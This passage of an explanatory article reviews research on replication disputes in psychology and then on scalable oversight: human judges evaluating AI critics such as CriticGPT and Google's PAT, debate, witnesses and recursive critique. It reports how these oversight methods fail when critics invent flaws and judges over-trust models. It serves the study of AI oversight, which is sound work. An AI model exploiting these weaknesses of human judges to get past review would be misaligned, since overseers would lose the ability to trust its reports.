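The other significant result came from a study of how goals of action or inaction affect later behavior. The effect was 0.09 in the laboratory, as the revised plan required, and 0.04 online, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a negotiation study, the effect was 0.23 under the revised plan and 0.06 under the old one. But only 119 people took part in the revised version, so the true effect could have been anywhere from about zero to 0.44.

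In the original study of racial attitudes, people's stated attitudes matched their implicit ones less closely when they were told to respond without bias. The 2015 replication in Italy was the only one of the ten that had succeeded. When Ebersole and colleagues repeated the study in the United States, as the objection implied they should, the effect was in the opposite direction, though not significant.

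The Stanford study suggests that both sides were partly right. Its effect was about the same whether or not viewers first watched a video explaining affirmative action. Neither version's result was significant by itself, but together they were good evidence of a real effect a little over half as large as the original. The 2015 failure therefore didn't mean that the finding was false, and the lack of background information probably hadn't weakened the effect.

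### How far the result extends

Design faults that the original authors and other reviewers could identify are no longer a convincing explanation for most of these ten failed replications. Small samples aren't either, because each new version had at least a 99 percent chance of detecting the original effect.

The results don't prove that the original findings were false. The experts may not have known which conditions their effects depended on, and the social setting may have changed since 2008. Anyone who defends one of these findings by proposing a new condition would have to explain why nobody mentioned it during the review. Even if an effect was real in 2008, researchers don't understand it well if they can't say in advance when it will appear.

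The results also don't show that expert advice is useless. If an effect doesn't exist, no plan can reproduce it, so a study of false findings can't show whether good advice helps people replicate true ones. The old plans had also benefited from original materials and an informal review. Ebersole and colleagues were therefore comparing careful replications with more careful ones, and their results don't justify sloppy replications.

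Ten studies are too few to represent psychology, and the team chose them because their authors had objected to the replication plans. This could have made expert revision look more useful than it usually is if those plans were unusually bad, or less useful if the original findings were unusually weak. The team also didn't retest the studies whose authors had never replied in 2015, which made up most of the studies without an endorsed replication. So nobody has fully explained why endorsed replications succeeded so much more often.

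Ebersole and colleagues needed nearly twenty times as many participants as the ten original studies combined, so researchers will probably never run a test like this for most disputes over a failed replication.

Replicators can, however, ask for expert criticism before they start. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) did so for every replication in a project covering 164 papers, which they report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Their replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect the original effects. About half of the papers replicated, including 49 percent of the 58 in psychology, and the median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Many findings evidently fail even in large replications that other researchers reviewed in advance.

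The psychology figure is higher than the 36 percent found in 2015, but advance review may not be the reason, because the two projects sampled papers from different journals and years. Tyner and colleagues got success rates from 29 to 75 percent, depending on which of 13 definitions of success they used. They published a list of the ways each replication differed from its original, but haven't yet analyzed whether replications that differed more failed more often.

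## Experiments on judging flaws that an AI has pointed out

Someone who judges an AI critic may know less about the subject than the critic does, unlike the psychologists who objected to failed replications, who knew their own studies well. The critic may also report flaws that don't exist. In a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, critiques helped people notice about 50 percent more flaws in text summaries, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws*. Later experiments used computer code, law, medicine and advanced mathematics, where it is often harder for a judge to tell whether the critic is right.

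### CriticGPT and planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They worried that the people rating its comments would struggle to check obscure ones, so most of the training used code with at least one bug the rater already knew about.

To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. For example, ChatGPT wrote a function that made a list of several empty lists. A contractor made every entry the same list, so adding a number to one entry added it to all of them. The contractor described the bug, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They also noted whether each critique had caught the bug, invented a problem or made a trivial complaint, such as that the function's name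 wasn't descriptive. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rank highly.

The researchers also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had introduced in its own code and a human rater had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to those of human contractors 63 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent when the bugs were planted. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

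CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues plotted these rates without giving exact figures, but described them as "still quite high". Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than critiques people wrote without help, so the contractors had evidently removed some of the false claims and left others in.

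Raters agreed fairly well about whether a critique had caught the bug described to them, but much less about other things, such as whether the critique contained a trivial complaint. When nobody had described a bug to them in advance, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Judging without a description is the more realistic test, because a programmer who needs a critic doesn't already know where the bug is.

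OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When people reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. This suggests that the critic found real problems, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that weren't real.

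### Why most accepted claims can be false

Suppose a critic claims to have found 100 flaws, of which 20 are real. Suppose also that a judge accepts 90 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Rejected | 2 | 56 | 58 |

Only 18 of the 42 claims the judge accepts are true, or 43 percent. The judge rules correctly on 74 of the 100 claims, while someone who rejected every claim unread would be right on about 80. If half the critic's claims were true, 75 percent of the same judge's acceptances would be right. With only 20 percent true, the judge would have to accept no more than 2.5 percent of the false claims for 90 percent of the acceptances to be right.

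A critic that reports more possible flaws can find more real ones, but a smaller share of its reports may be real. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely both to catch a bug and to include an invented one. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10 percent chance that one of them is a critical error. Ten readings would produce about 100 claims, of which one, on average, would be a critical error. The judge in the table would accept about 31 of those claims, and at least 29 of the accepted claims would be false.

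### Judges who trust the model

The rates in the table are invented, and a real judge's rates depend partly on how much the judge trusts the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually right but sometimes wrong. The participants judged answers rather than claims about flaws, but someone who trusts an answer too much will also be slow to accept that it has a flaw.

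In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model whose original answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. After these conversations, participants were right 71 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

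The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and participants ended up right in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to several questions. These methods may not work with a more capable model, which could be wrong without contradicting itself.

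In the second experiment, people had more time and could search the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence. Before searching, they read a long answer by GPT-4. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and the freelancers finished with about the same accuracy. Ten other people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer averaged 73 percent, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

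The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of a group paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident in a conclusion whenever they found support for any statement in the argument. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Anyone who looked up the words for "at the funeral" would have found that GPT-4 had translated them correctly. But both options began with those words, so this was no reason to prefer either one.

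In the March 2026 version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The results do show that a method should be required to score higher than copying the model's answers. In some earlier debate experiments, an AI adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so people who always believed it scored 50 percent. A method can beat 50 percent and still do worse than trusting a model that is right 75 percent of the time.

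### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly judge that an answer is wrong but misidentify the error. To test for this, Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws, a collection of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked or described the errors in most of the flawed solutions. Some errors were ordinary mistakes by AI models, while others were deliberate, including many that experts had rewritten to make them harder to notice.

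The table gives the results for 191 graduate-level science questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution. The last column shows how often the model identified the same first error as the experts.

| Model | Called a correct solution flawed | Called a flawed solution flawed | Identified the experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 68% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 75% | 41% |
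| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 96% | 53% |
| o3-mini | 45% | 96% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 92% | 65% |

A judge who checked only whether o3-mini had rejected the flawed solutions would have thought it nearly perfect. But in about a third of those solutions, it blamed the wrong step or gave a reason that didn't match the experts'. It also found fault with almost half of the correct solutions. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

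Some of the mismatches may not be mistakes by the models, because people can disagree about which step is the first error. Even when the researchers gave a model both the correct solution and the flawed one, its choice of the first error matched the experts' only 74 percent of the time.

The hardest test used explanations that were right about whether a program worked but wrong about why, and the models had to say what was wrong with each one. The best model matched an expert's answer 24 percent of the time, and a human programmer matched it 26 percent of the time. If programmers can't agree on what is wrong with a critic's explanation, it is hard to decide which of them should judge the critic.

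### Disputed answer keys

Researchers can score a critic only if they have an answer key showing which flaws are real, and experts sometimes disagree with the key. The medical part of FindTheFlaws began with 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the official key. Two clinicians worked on each question, typically for about half an hour. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether both clinicians had missed a hard question, the key was wrong, or the clinicians, who were mostly British, followed different practices from those tested in the American exam. They left these questions out of the scores.

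Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would make about 97 mistakes on the other 970 questions, and the key would also mark about 27 of its correct answers wrong. Errors in the key would therefore account for about 22 percent of its apparent mistakes. A model that is right 99 percent of the time would make about 10 real mistakes and have about 30 correct answers marked wrong, so errors in the key would account for about 75 percent. Critics who defend those correct answers would lose points.

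Sometimes there is no agreed specification to base an answer key on. A Lojban expert objected to 18 of the 48 grammar questions because both possible answers broke a rule. Another expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking this rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. As with memcpy, everyone could see what the sentences did, but they disagreed about the rules.

In the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments, experts looked for flaws in each sentence separately. They disagreed about roughly 18 percent of the 4,843 sentences, and the researchers excluded these from the scores. This made the answer key more reliable, but it also removed the flaw claims that would have been hardest to judge. A critic's score on the remaining sentences may be a poor guide to how the critic performs on sentences where experts disagree.

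*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers. Its answer key includes only errors that an author had acknowledged or that appeared in a retraction notice, and the paper warns that the key may still be missing real errors. An author's note may not list every result that a mistake affects, and a paper can contain smaller, unrelated mistakes. A critic that reports one of these may seem to have raised a false alarm. The key also can't include a flaw like the one Scholze and Stix claim to have found in Mochizuki's proof, because Mochizuki doesn't accept it and the journal hasn't retracted his papers.

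Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool, or PAT, on 29 SPOT errors from mathematics and computer science. PAT divides a paper into parts, reviews each part in depth and combines the results. It found 90 percent of the errors, while a single reading by its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent. The best score in the original SPOT paper was 21 percent, but Google used a more lenient grader that accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

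The PAT researchers argue that nearly everyone who wrote these papers would have caught their errors if they had used the tool. This assumes they would have recognized the real error among PAT's other claims. PAT found 90 percent of the known errors, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its claims were false.

### Authors judging claims about their own papers

Google has also tried PAT with authors who could judge its claims. In November 2025 and January 2026, it offered reviews to people submitting papers to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey.

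| Authors' answers | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| PAT found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| The feedback was mostly or very helpful | 93% | 91% |

Many authors found PAT's reviews helpful even though they didn't consider them mostly factual. Authors reported that PAT sometimes marked a correct argument as wrong. The reviews can still be helpful if an author can dismiss a false claim in a few minutes and a true one prevents an embarrassing mistake. One author said PAT had found a bug that the team had missed for months, and that fixing it added seven or eight pages. But authors know their own proofs, so an outside judge might need much longer to dismiss the same false claims.

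Google asked authors about whole reviews, so the survey doesn't show what share of PAT's individual claims they judged correct or how long they spent on the false ones. It also doesn't show whether a second expert would have agreed with the authors' judgments. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, and Google was evaluating its own tool.

### Witnesses and opposing critics

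Requiring the critic to supply a witness, a specific input that demonstrates the flaw, can help judges. In an example from the CriticGPT paper, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only in a directory called /safedir. The function checked whether a file's location began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A judge can confirm this by asking the function to open a file in /safedir2, without understanding the rest of the code.

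A single reading by Gemini accepted a false claim in a SPOT paper on dual Banach spaces, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. A judge needs to know the subject to check the counterexample, though probably not as well as someone who has to find the error.

None of these experiments compared judges who received a witness with judges who didn't, so they don't show how much witnesses help. The CriticGPT experiments used short pieces of code and didn't cover bugs spread across many lines, which can be hard to demonstrate or explain. A judge who rejected every claim without a witness would also reject some true ones. For example, Katz was right that Wiles's proof had a gap, but he couldn't have supplied a counterexample to a limit that was probably correct.

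Another approach is to let a second critic answer the first. In the first confirmation bias experiment, half the participants began by reading AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The planned tests found no clear benefit overall. Recchia and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier experiments where weak AI models were the judges.

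A second critic can also persuade a judge to reject a true claim. Suppose its replies lead the judge in the earlier example to reject half of the 24 false claims. If the judge still accepts all 18 true ones, 60 percent of the accepted claims will be true. If the replies also lead the judge to reject six of the true claims, only 50 percent will be true, and the judge will have missed eight of the 20 real flaws.

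The AI critic also has to be able to find the flaw. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors a working and a faulty solution to a difficult programming problem, with an AI critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't help significantly, which the researchers attribute to the critic's failure to spot the bugs.

### Smaller claims and critiques of critiques

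Judges might find a complicated claim easier to check if someone split it into smaller ones. In the second confirmation bias experiment, GPT-4 wrote a list of questions for half the freelancers to research when checking its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to help a nonexpert, so better questions might have produced a better result.

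The researchers also automated the process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split answers into individual facts, another program checked the facts online, and Claude used the results to decide whether the answer was right. This was no more accurate than asking a model directly. Unlike a count of primes, a legal argument can be wrong even if all its facts are correct, because the conclusion may not follow from them.

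These experiments split up answers rather than flaw claims. A flaw claim may be easier to split because it is often about one step, but the experiments don't test that.

In recursive critique, a judge evaluates critiques of critiques instead of the original work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each level is easier than the one before. They had 32 college graduates work on multiple-choice exam questions. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of those answers before choosing their own, and others also read two critiques of those answers.

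On high school math questions, accuracy rose from 66 percent for direct answers to 83 percent for critiques and 91 percent for critiques of critiques. Each stage took about 15 minutes, but people at the later stages also had everyone else's work to draw on, so Wen and colleagues calculated what a majority vote would achieve with the same total effort. Voting among first-level critiques gave 87 percent in math. In Chinese reading, voting matched critiques of critiques, and on a civil service exam it was one percentage point lower. Each subject had only 64 questions, so most of these differences amount to no more than a few questions.

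The researchers then had people judge AI models' critiques on harder questions. On difficult math problems, people working alone were right 44 percent of the time, and the larger of two models was right 63 percent of the time. People were right 69 percent of the time after reading the model's answers and 70 percent after reading its critiques of those answers. Adding another level of critique reduced their accuracy to 66 percent. Across two subjects and two models, the extra level made people less accurate in three of four comparisons.

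When AI models did the judging, recursive critique generally helped a weaker model supervise a stronger one. A stronger judge did better by critiquing the weaker model's answers directly, perhaps because the weaker model's own critiques were misleading.

In the experiments with human judges and AI critics, Wen and colleagues excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because critiques can't be compared usefully when all the answers are the same. But a judge most needs help when a model makes the same mistake every time, since its critiques may then repeat the mistake instead of exposing it.
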